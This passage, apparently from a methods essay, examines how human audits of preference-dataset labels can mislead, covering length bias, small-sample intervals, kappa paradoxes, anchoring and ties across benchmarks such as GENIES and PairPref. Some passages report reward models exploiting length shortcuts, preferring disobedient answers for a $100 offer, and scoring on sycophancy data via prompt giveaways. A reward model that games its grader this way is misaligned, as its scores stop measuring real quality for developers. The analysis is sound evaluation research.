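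Having raters listen to answers instead of reading them can reduce their preference for length, even without an instruction to ignore it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned people to read or listen to the same pairs of answers from PRISM. The 94 people in the final sample rated each answer from 1 to 100. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the length coefficient in their model was 4.92 points for text and 3.52 for speech, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Perhaps length impressed listeners less because they had to hear the whole answer.

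The two groups also preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement was noise, since agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues excluded answers with nearly equal ratings.

Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their stated general priorities, such as how much they valued factuality over creativity, did not predict the weight they gave to length. An instruction that names length may work better than one that only asks for "quality". But these participants presumably disliked long answers already, while an instruction has to change the judgements of people who like them.

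Asking raters whether they ignored length would be a weak test, because a rater who finds a long answer "more helpful" may sincerely say yes. PRISM participants' stated reasons for their choices followed the qualities they perceived in an answer more closely than its measurable features.

Telling raters to ignore one surface feature also leaves them open to influence from others. The experts in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* were told to ignore formatting, but were given no such instruction about length. Answers from the model trained on the expert examples averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the original model, and were longer on 79% of the prompts. The experts preferred the trained model in 78% of the judgements that had a winner. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have preferred it about as often. The correlation between extra length and winning was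 only 0.36, so the experts were not simply picking the longer answer, but their preference rate cannot show how much length contributed.

### Two raters with the same score

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs and the label favours the longer response in 80 of them. A rater who always picks the longer response agrees with the label on 80 pairs. A rater who ignores length and matches four out of five labels, whether they favour the longer or the shorter response, also agrees on 80.

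| Rater | Label favours the longer response (80 pairs) | Label favours the shorter response (20 pairs) | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer | 80 matched (100%) | 0 matched (0%) | 80% |
| Ignores length | 64 matched (80%) | 16 matched (80%) | 80% |

Chance correction doesn't help distinguish the two raters, because both get a kappa of 0.60 in a blind, forced-choice check. Kappa removes the agreement expected from someone who ignores the pair, but the first rater looks at the pair and uses the wrong feature.

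A higher agreement rate is more informative. Let q be the share of pairs where the label favours the longer response, L the rater's agreement on those pairs, and S the agreement on the rest. Overall agreement p is then

p = qL + (1 − q)S

Since L can't exceed 1, S must be at least

(p − q) / (1 − q)

whenever p is above q. With q at 80%, an agreement rate of 95% means that the rater matched at least 75% of the labels that favour the shorter response. An agreement rate of 85% guarantees only 25%, and 80% guarantees nothing. Readers can do this calculation for any check, but only if the researchers report q.

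Even if raters ignore length completely, their agreement with the labels doesn't rule out that a model can score well by picking the longer response. Suppose that such raters match 95% of the labels, and that the labels favour the longer response in 80% of pairs. A model that recognises the better response in a random half of the pairs and picks the longer one in the other half would be right on all of the first half and 80% of the second, so it would score 90%. If the labels favoured the longer response only half the time, the same model would score 75%. The raters' agreement would be 95% whether the model reached its 90% this way or by judging 90% of the pairs correctly. Reward models do often keep using length.

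### How to measure the influence of length

The simplest remedy is to report the length-only baseline, which is the accuracy of always picking the longer response or always picking the shorter one. This requires no raters. In the example, the baseline is 80%, so human agreement and model scores should both be compared with 80% instead of 50%.

*PIKA* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset in which a reward model picked the best of five responses to each prompt. Across 5,000 prompts, the chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five won 30.8% of the time. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor. That seems fair, but length still had a noticeable link with winning, since a random pick would choose the longest response 20% of the time. These figures don't show whether the length-only baseline is high or low, because it depends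 on how often the chosen response is longer, not on the average difference.

Researchers can also measure agreement separately for pairs where humans preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Saito and colleagues did this for model judges and based their measure of bias on the gap between the two groups, with zero meaning equal agreement. The measure was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for the older GPT-3.5. A rater who always picks the longer response would have 100% agreement in the first group and 0% in the second.

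A small check may have too few pairs to measure agreement separately on labels that favour the shorter response. If a rater matches 16 of 20 such labels, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%. A better check would draw 50 pairs where the label favours the longer response and 50 where it favours the shorter one, then weight the two agreement rates 80 to 20 to estimate agreement on the whole dataset.

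Random label errors can produce a gap between the groups even if the rater doesn't favour length. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. The errors move 80 pairs into the group whose labels favour the shorter response, and 20 pairs out of it. That group now has 260 pairs, 80 of them mislabelled, while the other group has 740, with 20 mislabelled. A perfect rater would match 97% of the labels that favour the longer response and 69% of those that favour the shorter.

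This probably inflates the gaps that Saito and colleagues found. The people who labelled the Anthropic data favoured longer responses, and their labels are noisy, so GPT-4 may have been right in some of its disagreements with them about the shorter ones.

Researchers can remove this problem by keeping only pairs of nearly equal length, or by keeping equal numbers of pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is. A rater who always picks the longer response then scores 50%. In the example, balancing would leave 40 of the 100 pairs, and those might not represent the rest. Padding and cutting answers, as in *Judging the Judges*, keeps more of the material and makes it clearer which response should win, though padded answers may read unnaturally.

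To learn whether the instruction works, researchers would need to give it to a random half of the raters and have both halves judge the same pairs. Label errors would affect both groups equally, so any difference in how often they picked the longer response would come from the instruction or from chance. Such a study would have to be larger than most checks. If raters normally pick the longer response 60% of the time and the instruction lowers that to 50%, each group would need about 390 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting the change. More judgements would be needed if each rater judged many pairs, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

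### When the longer response is better

Longer responses are sometimes better because of what they add. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for lengthy pieces of writing, short responses are more common among the rejected ones. The paper argues that this does not necessarily reflect a bias, because detail matters in long-form writing and longer responses often contain more useful information. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* makes a similar point about its own results. Its guidelines asked for completeness, and the original model's shorter answers often left out necessary context, though the paper cannot rule out a separate effect of wordiness.

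The argument defends the labels well but the benchmark less well, because a model that simply picks the longer response gets the same credit as one that detects the missing context. In *Long-form RewardBench*, many of the chosen responses came from large proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, so length could also indicate which model wrote a response, even where the extra detail added nothing.

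A blanket instruction to ignore length can therefore be a mistake. A rater who takes it literally might excuse a short answer that omits half of what the user asked for. The exception in the *MatrixReward* prompt deals with this when length is part of the criterion. For other criteria, researchers could tell raters to penalise missing content but give no credit for extra words.

The instruction also has to match the standard used to produce the labels. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* allowed human labellers to call one response "much better" because of major differences in readability and formatting. If raters told to ignore formatting checked those labels, some of the disagreements would come from the change in standard rather than from errors in the labels.

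## One student, seven datasets

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 68 preference datasets for *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* and had one undergraduate judge 21 to 25 pairs from each of seven. They report an average agreement of 93.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 98%. Agreement was perfect on five datasets, nearly perfect on one and barely better than guessing on the other.

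GENIES is a benchmark of how reward models generalise. Developers would like to train a reward model on instructions that people can check, such as writing a grocery list, and then rely on it for instructions that people can't check. Nobody can measure directly whether this works, so Clymer and colleagues studied similar kinds of generalisation where the answers are known. They trained a reward model on one dataset, the source, and tested it on another, the target. For example, one source was Python problems and its target was questions about US history. They built 69 such pairs, called distribution shifts, and picked 15 difficult ones for the benchmark.

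ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets in full, and GPT-4 filtered them. Another 33 mix generated and existing text, and in most of these ChatGPT wrote only the worse response. The remaining 11 come entirely from existing sources.

The findings depend on the labels being correct. For example, reward models trained on ordinary instructions preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. If the labels in that test set had marked the wrong response as better, the models would have been right.

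### Nine of the ten disagreements

The researchers chose the seven datasets at random. The intervals below come from an exact method that suits small samples, and are not in the paper.

| Dataset | Generated? | Agreement | Exact 95% interval | Flagged as problematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpaca_easy | Yes | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 78.1% to 99.9% | 0 of 23 |
| math_easy | Yes | 24 of 24 (100%) | 85.8% to 100% | 2 of 24 (8.3%) |
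| creative_writing | Yes | 25 of 25 (100%) | 86.3% to 100% | 0 of 25 |
| cooking | Yes | 23 of 23 (100%) | 85.2% to 100% | 1 of 23 (4.3%) |
| code | Partly | 21 of 21 (100%) | 83.9% to 100% | 3 of 21 (14.3%) |
| change_my_view | No | 14 of 23 (60.9%) | 38.5% to 80.3% | 0 of 23 |
| pursue_goals | Yes | 25 of 25 (100%) | 86.3% to 100% | 0 of 25 |

In total, the student matched 154 of 164 labels, or 93.9%. The published 93.8% is the average of the seven percentages, which gives each dataset equal weight. The two figures are close only because the samples were similar in size.

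Nine of the ten disagreements come from change_my_view. Without it, the student matched 140 of 141 labels, or 99.3%. The remaining disagreement is in alpaca_easy, the only dataset in the table with an agreement rate near the 93.8% average. That average is likely to be either somewhat too low or far too high as a prediction for another GENIES dataset.

The labels in change_my_view are also of a different kind, because they come from the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, a collection of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so a comment counts as better if it was posted later than the other and still earned a higher score. The student therefore had to guess which of two comments in a debate forum had been more popular. Random guessing would match at least 14 of 23 such labels about one time in five.

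The labels here record votes, which are hard to predict from the text alone, so a low score doesn't mean the labels are wrong. Stanford warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that voters can see the current score, which tends to draw more votes to comments already ahead. A model trained on the whole collection predicted 72% to 73% of the labels correctly, and between 65% and 80% in individual forums.

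The student matched 119 of 120 labels on the five fully generated datasets, so the published average understates the agreement rate for synthetic data.

### Counting datasets instead of pairs

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the interval of 89% to 98%. They probably used something similar to the textbook formula, which gives 90% to 98% when applied to the 164 pairs as one random sample. Such an interval accounts for chance in which pairs were drawn from these seven datasets, but not for the choice of datasets.

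Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a different calculation when test questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's result typically falls from the true value, should then reflect the differences between groups. With p as overall agreement and n as the total number of pairs, the formula comes to roughly

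SE = (1/n) × √( Σ (m − kp)² )

where the sum runs over the datasets, k is the number of pairs judged in a dataset, and m is the number of labels matched there. If agreement were the same everywhere, each m would be close to kp and the differences would be small. In change_my_view the student matched 14 labels where the overall rate predicts 21.6. That one dataset contributes 58 of the 68 units in the sum.

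The standard error is 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.9 when the grouping is ignored. The ratio of 2.7 is large but not unusual, since Miller found a ratio of 3.05 on a real reading-comprehension test. The 95% interval is now 84% to 104%.

The impossible upper end is a sign that the formula needs more than seven groups. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that intervals of this type were still unreliable on small grouped datasets. They also argue that researchers should analyse a benchmark's sub-tasks separately, because questions from different sub-tasks aren't drawn from one population.

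A cruder calculation avoids the impossible values. One of the seven audited datasets had low agreement. If the seven were drawn at random from a large pool, anywhere from 0.4% to 58% of the datasets in the pool could have low agreement. If every dataset in the pool resembles either change_my_view, at 61%, or the other six, at 99%, the average agreement over the pool could be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

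This ignores the origin of each dataset, which is known. Weighting the audited rates by the numbers of fully generated, mixed and existing datasets gives 93.4%, almost the same as the published average. But the rate for all 33 mixed datasets would then be based on 21 pairs of code, and the rate for the 11 existing ones on 23 pairs of Reddit comments.

### What 25 out of 25 allows

Five of the seven datasets had perfect agreement, for which the textbook interval has zero width.

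Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an exact bound for this case. If the true agreement rate is p, the chance of matching all n labels is p multiplied by itself n times. The lower bound is the value of p at which this chance becomes too small to take seriously:

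pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n)

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so α is 0.025. For 25 pairs, p is 0.025^(1/25), or 86.3%. A researcher who cares only about the lower end can set α at 0.05, which gives 88.7%.

So the student could match all 25 creative_writing labels even if they would reject one in eight across the whole dataset. A true agreement rate of 95% would produce 25 matches out of 25 more than a quarter of the time. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm, and the same caution applies to labels. The student would have had to match 72 labels without a disagreement to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%, and 368 to raise it to 99%.

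If all five datasets with perfect scores had true agreement rates of 95%, the chance of matching all 118 labels would be about 0.2%. It is therefore very unlikely that all five rates are that low, but any one of them could be.

### Correct labels that give themselves away

The student also flagged a pair as problematic if the instruction made no sense or was badly posed, if it was unclear which response was better, or if a response gave the answer away. The student flagged six of the 164 pairs, three of them in the code dataset. In one of those three, comments in the program showed where all the bugs were.

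That pair is labeled correctly, because the program with the bugs is the worse one. But a reward model can choose correctly by reading the comments, without working out what the program does. Perhaps ChatGPT marked the flaws because it had been asked for flawed code.

The comments make the pair easier for people too. A student who can't find a bug on their own can still choose the other program if a comment points out the bug. So 100% agreement on such pairs doesn't show that the student understood the code, or that a model would need to.

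Every pair the student flagged in the audit comes from a dataset with perfect agreement, so if the researchers had reported only agreement, all six faulty pairs would have counted as successes. Oddly, the student found no pair ambiguous in change_my_view, where the choices were little better than guesses. The student may have flagged obvious defects and missed close calls.

If one pair in 21 gives away its answer, a model that uses the clue and otherwise guesses will score 52% instead of 50%. If all three flagged pairs did so, it would score 57%. The sample is too small to show how common giveaways are, since 3 flags in 21 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 36%.

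A giveaway can also affect a whole dataset, like the typeset answers in RewardBench's mathematics section. Clymer and colleagues noticed that the correct answers in their sycophancy datasets, which test whether a model panders to the user, correlated perfectly with particular prompts. A model trained on such data could learn the prompts and score well without recognising pandering. The researchers therefore made cleaned versions to estimate a model's capabilities.

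### The fifteen test sets

Only two of the seven audited datasets appear in the final benchmark. It uses alpaca_easy as the source for a shift to harder instructions and change_my_view as the target for models trained on mathematics. It also includes datasets related to some of the other five, such as code_easy and code_hard.

The student thus checked only one of the fifteen test sets, change_my_view, and it had by far the lowest agreement of the seven datasets. The other fourteen test sets have no human agreement rate of their own, and neither does alpaca_mmlu, a mixture of general instructions and exam questions that is the source in eight of the fifteen shifts.

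Some of the unaudited labels are probably sound anyway. Anyone can derive the answer to a ranking_logic puzzle, such as which of seven materials is second densest, from its clues. TruthfulQA, another target, is an established set of questions about common misconceptions.

The models' accuracy is also indirect evidence about the labels. When the researchers trained and tested models on the same kind of data, the standard method averaged 94% accuracy on the benchmark's targets. Random label errors can't be very common, because a model can't predict them. Consistent errors and giveaways would raise the 94%, though, because a model can learn them.

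Other features of the benchmark make it risky to generalize from the audit's figure. Most GENIES datasets pair a response that egregiously fails with one that is clearly appropriate, which helps explain the high agreement. The researchers name the "quality" shifts as the exception, where the two responses can both be fairly good and so are harder to tell apart. One of the fifteen targets, alpaca_high_quality, belongs to that group.

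The audited and test datasets also differ in difficulty, which the researchers define by how many English speakers could evaluate a task. The audit covered alpaca_easy and math_easy, but the benchmark tests models on alpaca_hard and code_hard, where by that definition fewer people could check the labels.

The choice of shifts is a further reason for caution, because the researchers picked ones across which models generalised poorly after standard training. They wanted to study poor generalisation, but unreliable labels would produce the same low scores. Change_my_view may be an example. The published results imply that a model trained on mathematics matched between 55% and 59% of the dataset's labels. It would be a mistake to read that score as a failure to generalise, because the student, reading the same comments, matched only 61%.

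With the same effort, the student could have judged ten or eleven pairs from each of the fifteen targets. Eleven matches out of eleven would put the lower bound on a dataset's agreement rate at only 72%. But these checks would probably have revealed a test set with agreement near 60%, and the benchmark's scores depend on the test sets.

### A shortcut that survives counterexamples

In one of the fifteen shifts, the researchers deliberately made length predict the better response. The better response is always the shorter one in the training set, alpaca_short, and always the longer one in the test set, alpaca_long. A model that learns to pick the shorter response will get every training pair right and every test pair wrong.

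This is roughly what happened to LLaMA-30B, a Meta language model that the researchers turned into a reward model. GENIES reports each method's improvement over an untrained baseline, divided by the best accuracy that any method reached with training data from the target. On this shift, standard training scored 0.00 and random guessing scored 0.52. If the best accuracy was close to 100%, as it was for most targets, then the baseline got nearly every pair wrong, and the trained model did no better. A method that classifies responses from the model's internal activations scored 0.63, or about 60% accuracy.

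The researchers then mixed pairs from the target into the training data. For some shifts, 6 such pairs among 650 completely changed how the model generalised. On the shift from short to long responses, the model kept using length even when 10% of the training pairs contradicted it.

In a run where contradicting pairs made up 5% of the data, the model's training error fell essentially to zero, so it must have learned them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised these pairs as exceptions before giving up the rule. A model with 30 billion parameters can easily memorise a few dozen exceptions.

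Human raters would probably have found nothing wrong with alpaca_short, because even a rater who ignored length could agree with every label. The experiment also suggests that a few counterexamples don't make an unbalanced dataset safe, since a model can fit them and still rely on length elsewhere.

### What one rater cannot reveal

With only one rater, the cause of a disagreement is unclear. The one label that the student rejected in alpaca_easy may be wrong, the student may have misread a response, or sensible people might differ on that pair. A second rater's opinion on the same pair would help separate these explanations. The same applies to the nine disagreements in change_my_view, where a second student might also have matched 14 labels, but not the same ones.

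Agreement is no easier to interpret than disagreement. The student may have matched a wrong label because of a misconception shared with ChatGPT, most likely on technical material. The audit doesn't show how well the student could find bugs in code without comments pointing to them.

No formula can estimate how much people differ from these 164 judgements, because they all come from one person. Miller's calculation would treat them as a single group, so the deviations from the overall rate would add up to zero and the standard error would be zero. That wouldn't mean that another student would have made the same choices.

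The paper also leaves out what the student was told and whether the labels were hidden. The 61% agreement on change_my_view suggests they were hidden, at least for that dataset, because a student who could see which comment had won would probably have accepted more of the labels.

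## Choosing blind and confirming a label already shown

Raters who choose blind have to work out an answer, while raters shown the dataset label only have to decide whether to object to it. Two checks from 2026, one using each method, both reported rates above 98%.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the Value Conflict Dilemma dataset, built to train models on opposed preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. GPT-4o wrote everyday decisions with two to five options each and labelled every option with the preference it reflected. Its instructions required all the options to be reasonable. Options labelled as risk-taking are the better responses for a user who likes risk and the worse ones for a cautious user.

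Human annotators saw 200 of these scenarios with their labels and judged whether each label was right. Each annotator judged 25 scenarios, with some overlap. They confirmed 98.29% of the labels, and the researchers report 97.23% agreement across annotators.

The 98.29% is the share of individual option labels that annotators confirmed, not the share of scenarios. If the rejected labels were spread evenly, annotators would confirm every label in 96.6% of the scenarios with two options and 91.7% of those with five. The rejections may instead cluster in a few badly written scenarios, which would leave more scenarios with every label confirmed.

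### Judging without the labels

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when to set a user's preference aside. Each item has a stored preference, a request, four possible replies and two situations. The preference should guide the answer in only one of the situations.

In one item, the user likes food so hot that it numbs the mouth, and asks "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user isn't sharing the food. In the second, the user is sharing with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The four replies suggest a hot pot with extra chilies, a hot pot at medium heat, a mild noodle soup, and checking whether the restaurant still delivers tonight. A model succeeds if it picks the extra chilies in the first situation and either milder dish in the second.

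Two annotators independently judged 200 of the 1,227 items, with the labels hidden and the situations and replies in random order. For each of the 400 situations, they decided whether the preference should guide the answer. They also marked every reply they found acceptable, which could be several or none, and could say they were uncertain.

The annotators agreed on whether the preference applied in 397 situations, or 99.25%. This figure compares the annotators with each other, not with the dataset labels. In 196 of the 200 items, or 98%, both annotators judged that the preference applied in one situation but not the other. Their answers matched the dataset labels in 180 items, or 90% of the 200. In the other 16, both annotators thought the labels were reversed.

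The reversals probably came from late changes to the text. Before the annotators started, the researchers revised 112 situations in 107 items. All 93 unrevised items matched the dataset's direction, so all 16 reversals were among the revised ones. Perhaps the new wording changed which situation suited the preference while the labels stayed the same.

The 90% therefore doesn't estimate the benchmark's error rate, because the researchers tested models on the original wording. The perfect result for the unrevised items doesn't either, since the researchers may have left those items alone because they looked sound. If the sample is typical, the researchers would have revised about half of the benchmark's items, and the paper reports no human check of the original wording of such items.

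### What each percentage counts

| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Do the annotators agree on whether the preference applies? | 397 of 400 situations | 99.25% |
| Do both see a contrast between the two situations? | 196 of 200 items | 98% |
| Do both see the contrast that the dataset claims? | 180 of 200 items | 90% |
| Do they agree on whether a particular reply is acceptable? | 1,386 of 1,580 replies | 87.7% |
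| Do both accept the reply that follows the preference, where the labels say it applies? | 157 of 200 items | 78.5% |
| Do they mark exactly the same set of replies as acceptable? | 248 of 400 situations | 62% |

The 62% is low mostly because it counts agreement only when the annotators match on all four replies to a situation. They agreed on 87.7% of individual replies. If those agreements were independent, they would match on all four in 0.877⁴, or 59%, of situations. Some mismatches also don't affect a model's score. For example, one annotator might accept both milder dishes and the other only the soup, but the benchmark gives credit for either.

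The 78.5% is more worrying, because it means that in 43 of the 200 items at least one annotator did not accept the reply that the benchmark counts as correct when the preference applies. Both annotators rejected that reply in 165 items when the preference should be set aside. Both annotators therefore agreed with both parts of the answer key in at least 122 items and at most 157.

The main text of *PairPref* gives only the 99.25%, and the lower rates are in an appendix. A summary could call any of the six rates "human agreement", but only the 90% and the 78.5% measure agreement between the annotators' judgements and the dataset's answers.

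### When nearly every answer is yes

The annotators also judged whether the stored preference was still valid, and both answered yes in all 400 situations. Two people who always answer yes are certain to agree, so the agreement expected by chance is also 100%. Kappa is then undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

Two careful annotators would produce this result if every preference was valid, but so would two annotators who ticked "yes" without reading. Because neither annotator in the sample reported an invalid preference, the result can't show whether they would have recognised one.

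The annotators did find a few exceptions when they judged whether the request was natural and answerable:

| | Annotator B accepts | Annotator B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A accepts** | 391 | 6 | 397 |
| **Annotator A rejects** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | 394 | 6 | 400 |

Raw agreement is 391 out of 400, or 97.75%. If the annotators' rejections had nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement would be

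0.9925 × 0.985 + 0.0075 × 0.015 = 97.77%

The annotators did very slightly worse than that, so kappa is −0.010. They rejected nine requests between them but none in common.

Similar raw agreement can give a very different kappa when both categories are common. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), a person and a model judge agreed on 97 of 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.94. The person put 38 answers in one category and 62 in the other.

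*High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes the paradox in medical data, where it became clear when one category made up more than 60% of cases. For the table above, Gwet's AC1 would be 0.98, which avoids the strange negative value but gives a near-perfect score to annotators who never rejected the same request. For a question about rare faults, the number of faults the annotators found in common is more useful to report.

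The same problem affects the agreement across annotators in the Value Conflict Dilemma check. If the 97.23% is the share of labels on which two annotators gave the same verdict, and each rejected 1.71% of labels, they would agree on 96.6% even if their rejections were unrelated, so kappa would be only about 0.18. Both would have rejected about one in ten of the labels that at least one of them rejected. The 97.23% is therefore weak evidence that the annotators could identify wrong labels.

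Researchers can avoid this by balancing the sample. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two authors judged 50 outputs that a model judge had passed and 50 that it had failed. Their verdicts matched the model's on 91% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.82. The makers of a preference dataset don't know which labels are wrong, but they could reverse some on purpose and count how many the annotators reject. Reversed labels on clear-cut items are easier to spot than natural errors, so this test would probably overstate how many real errors the annotators catch.

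### Why a visible label raises agreement

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Accepting a label also takes less thought than rejecting it, because a rater who objects needs a reason. Raters may trust the label's source, or assume that a system follows some logic and explain away its mistakes.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found anchoring when people edited a program's grammatical analysis of sentences. The edited analyses were worse than analyses people made without seeing the program's output, and judging the program against them overstated its accuracy.

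In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured a much larger effect with language models. Crowdworkers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations about Covid with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people judged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had chosen, while those who saw GPT-4's tags first chose 81% to 87% of them.

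GPT-4 also appeared to perform better as a result. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against tags from unaided workers and 0.79 against tags from workers who had seen its suggestions. The workers with suggestions were no faster, so they probably weren't just clicking through. Showing all annotators the same suggestions can also make them agree more with each other, as it did here. This is another reason not to count the 97.23% as independent support for the Value Conflict Dilemma labels.

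Tagging themes is quite subjective, and anchoring may be weaker when there is a right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports along with an emissions figure supposedly found by AI, and asked "Is this correct?" Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they needed to understand the task's rules to recognise.

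Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures, as the effort explanation predicts. Their accuracy hardly changed, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. But every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made without one.

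In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions. The median expert also accepted 17% of the wrong suggestions, and one expert accepted 58%.

These results give a rough idea of how many errors a confirmation check could miss. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong and b the share of wrong labels that annotators accept. If annotators accept every correct label, they reject e(1 − b) of all labels. The annotators for the Value Conflict Dilemma rejected 1.71%, so

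e = 1.71% / (1 − b)

If the annotators accepted 17% of the wrong labels (b = 17%), like the median expert, 2.1% of all the labels would be wrong. If they accepted 69%, as for the rule-based errors in the emissions experiment, 5.5% would be wrong. Anchoring of this strength would still leave about 94% or more of the labels correct. But the check didn't measure b, and the error rate would be 17% if b were 90%.

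Some evidence suggests that b was not that high. In another check in the same paper, people saw a GPT model's scores for open-ended answers and accepted only 83% of the scores as reasonable. Annotators in other studies have also rejected many suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected 101 suggestions that a post supported a measure and 88 that it was a neutral comment. The paper concludes that the students weren't very susceptible to the model's errors, although the examples it discusses were fairly easy for people to judge.

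### When to show the label

Confirming a given label saves time when an answer is harder to find than to verify. For example, a rater can check a reported bug in a long program much faster than they can search for one. Confirmation probably saved little time for the Value Conflict Dilemma, because an annotator who reads an option and considers whether "risk-taking" fits could just as quickly choose between "risk-taking" and "risk-averse".

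Suggested labels can also make people more accurate. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), 54 participants labelled data with or without suggestions, and average accuracy was 72% without them and 78% to 79% with them. This is a good reason to show labels to people producing a dataset, but not to people checking one, because a check needs judgements that don't depend on the labels.

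The best argument for showing raters a label and asking them to confirm it is that blind raters may apply the wrong standard when labels follow a stated rule. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), three annotators judged whether a model had drawn its answer from the passages it was given or from its own memory. Their majority disagreed with the automatic label on 20 items. In 18 of these, the automatic label was "passages" and the annotators chose "memory". Annotators tended to treat a plainly false answer as the model's own mistake even when it repeated the passage, so such disagreements are weak evidence that the labels are wrong.

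The Value Conflict Dilemma labels also follow from written definitions, so it is reasonable to ask raters whether an option fits the definition. But participants in the emissions experiment missed most errors involving the rules, even though the rules were on the screen. Showing raters the definition and hiding the label would be safer.

Researchers can also use both methods in sequence. In *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, annotators first chose labels blind. Once those labels were locked, they saw the automatic labels with the reasons behind them and marked each one "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". *RITE* reports the blind comparison as its main result because the reasons may have influenced the later answers. The second stage can still show whether a disagreement came from a wrong label or a misread rule.

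Having a rater judge blind and then reconsider after seeing the model's reasons is only useful if the researchers report the blind result separately. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe an early check of a model that matched predicted research ideas to later papers. An expert judged the matches blind, reconsidered any disagreements after seeing the model's reasons, and upheld 36 of 40. They call this 90% "an optimistic reconciled estimate" and do not cite it as the model's precision. They replaced the check with a blind study with eight annotators.

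### Ties and several acceptable answers

Even in a blind check, agreement depends on which answers raters can give. Suppose a dataset has 100 preference pairs. In 70 of them one response is clearly better and the label is correct. In the other 30 the responses are equally good, so the label is arbitrary. A careful rater could get any of these results:

| Answers allowed | Counting rule | Matches | Agreement |
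|---|---|---|---|
| One response | Count every pair | About 85 of 100 | 85% |
| One response or a tie | Count ties as mismatches | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| One response or a tie | Leave ties out | 70 of 70 | 100% |
| Every acceptable response | Count a match if the labelled response is among them | 100 of 100 | 100% |

A rater who sees the labels could agree with anywhere from 70% to 100% of them. When the responses are equally good, the label shown is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and accepting it is easier than rejecting it.

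Leaving out ties is reasonable if the goal is to test whether the label is right when one response is better. But it hides that 30 of the pairs are poor test items, so researchers should report the number of ties along with the agreement rate. The denominator can matter as much when some items have no reference label. In *CausalVerify* (2026), the human label matched the consensus label on 18 papers, which is 72% of the 25 papers with a consensus label but 60% of all 30.

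Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, had people compare chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They kept ties as a separate answer because indifference is a meaningful result in such a comparison, but warned that frequent ties can inflate raw agreement. If two raters each call 80% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly between the two chatbot answers, they will agree on 66% of pairs by chance.

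A forced choice can also distort comparisons between model judges. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that people and models may agree on which answers are reasonable but differ in how they pick one. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. With the usual methods, they selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

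A forced choice also can't show that every response is bad. In 20 of PairPref's 400 situations, both annotators found all four replies unacceptable. If they had been forced to choose, they might have picked the reply labelled as preferred, and the check would have counted those choices as agreement.

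## When raters disagree with each other

When a rater disagrees with a dataset label, having several people judge the same pair helps settle which is wrong. But people often disagree with each other, and researchers then have to decide what counts as the human answer.

### Auditing the pairs that a filter removed

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, built preference pairs to train a model that scores grammar corrections. Each pair contains two corrections of the same faulty English sentence. Some corrections change as little as possible, while others rewrite the sentence to make it more fluent. Three language models from different companies judged 8,093 pairs and had to choose a winner in each, even if it was only marginally better. The researchers kept the 4,846 pairs on which all three agreed and discarded the 3,247 on which they split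 two to one.

Four annotators then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. They could choose either correction or mark the pair as difficult, and the researchers counted a consensus when at least three annotators chose the same correction. For the discarded pairs, the label is presumably the choice of the two models that agreed.

| | Kept pairs | Discarded pairs |
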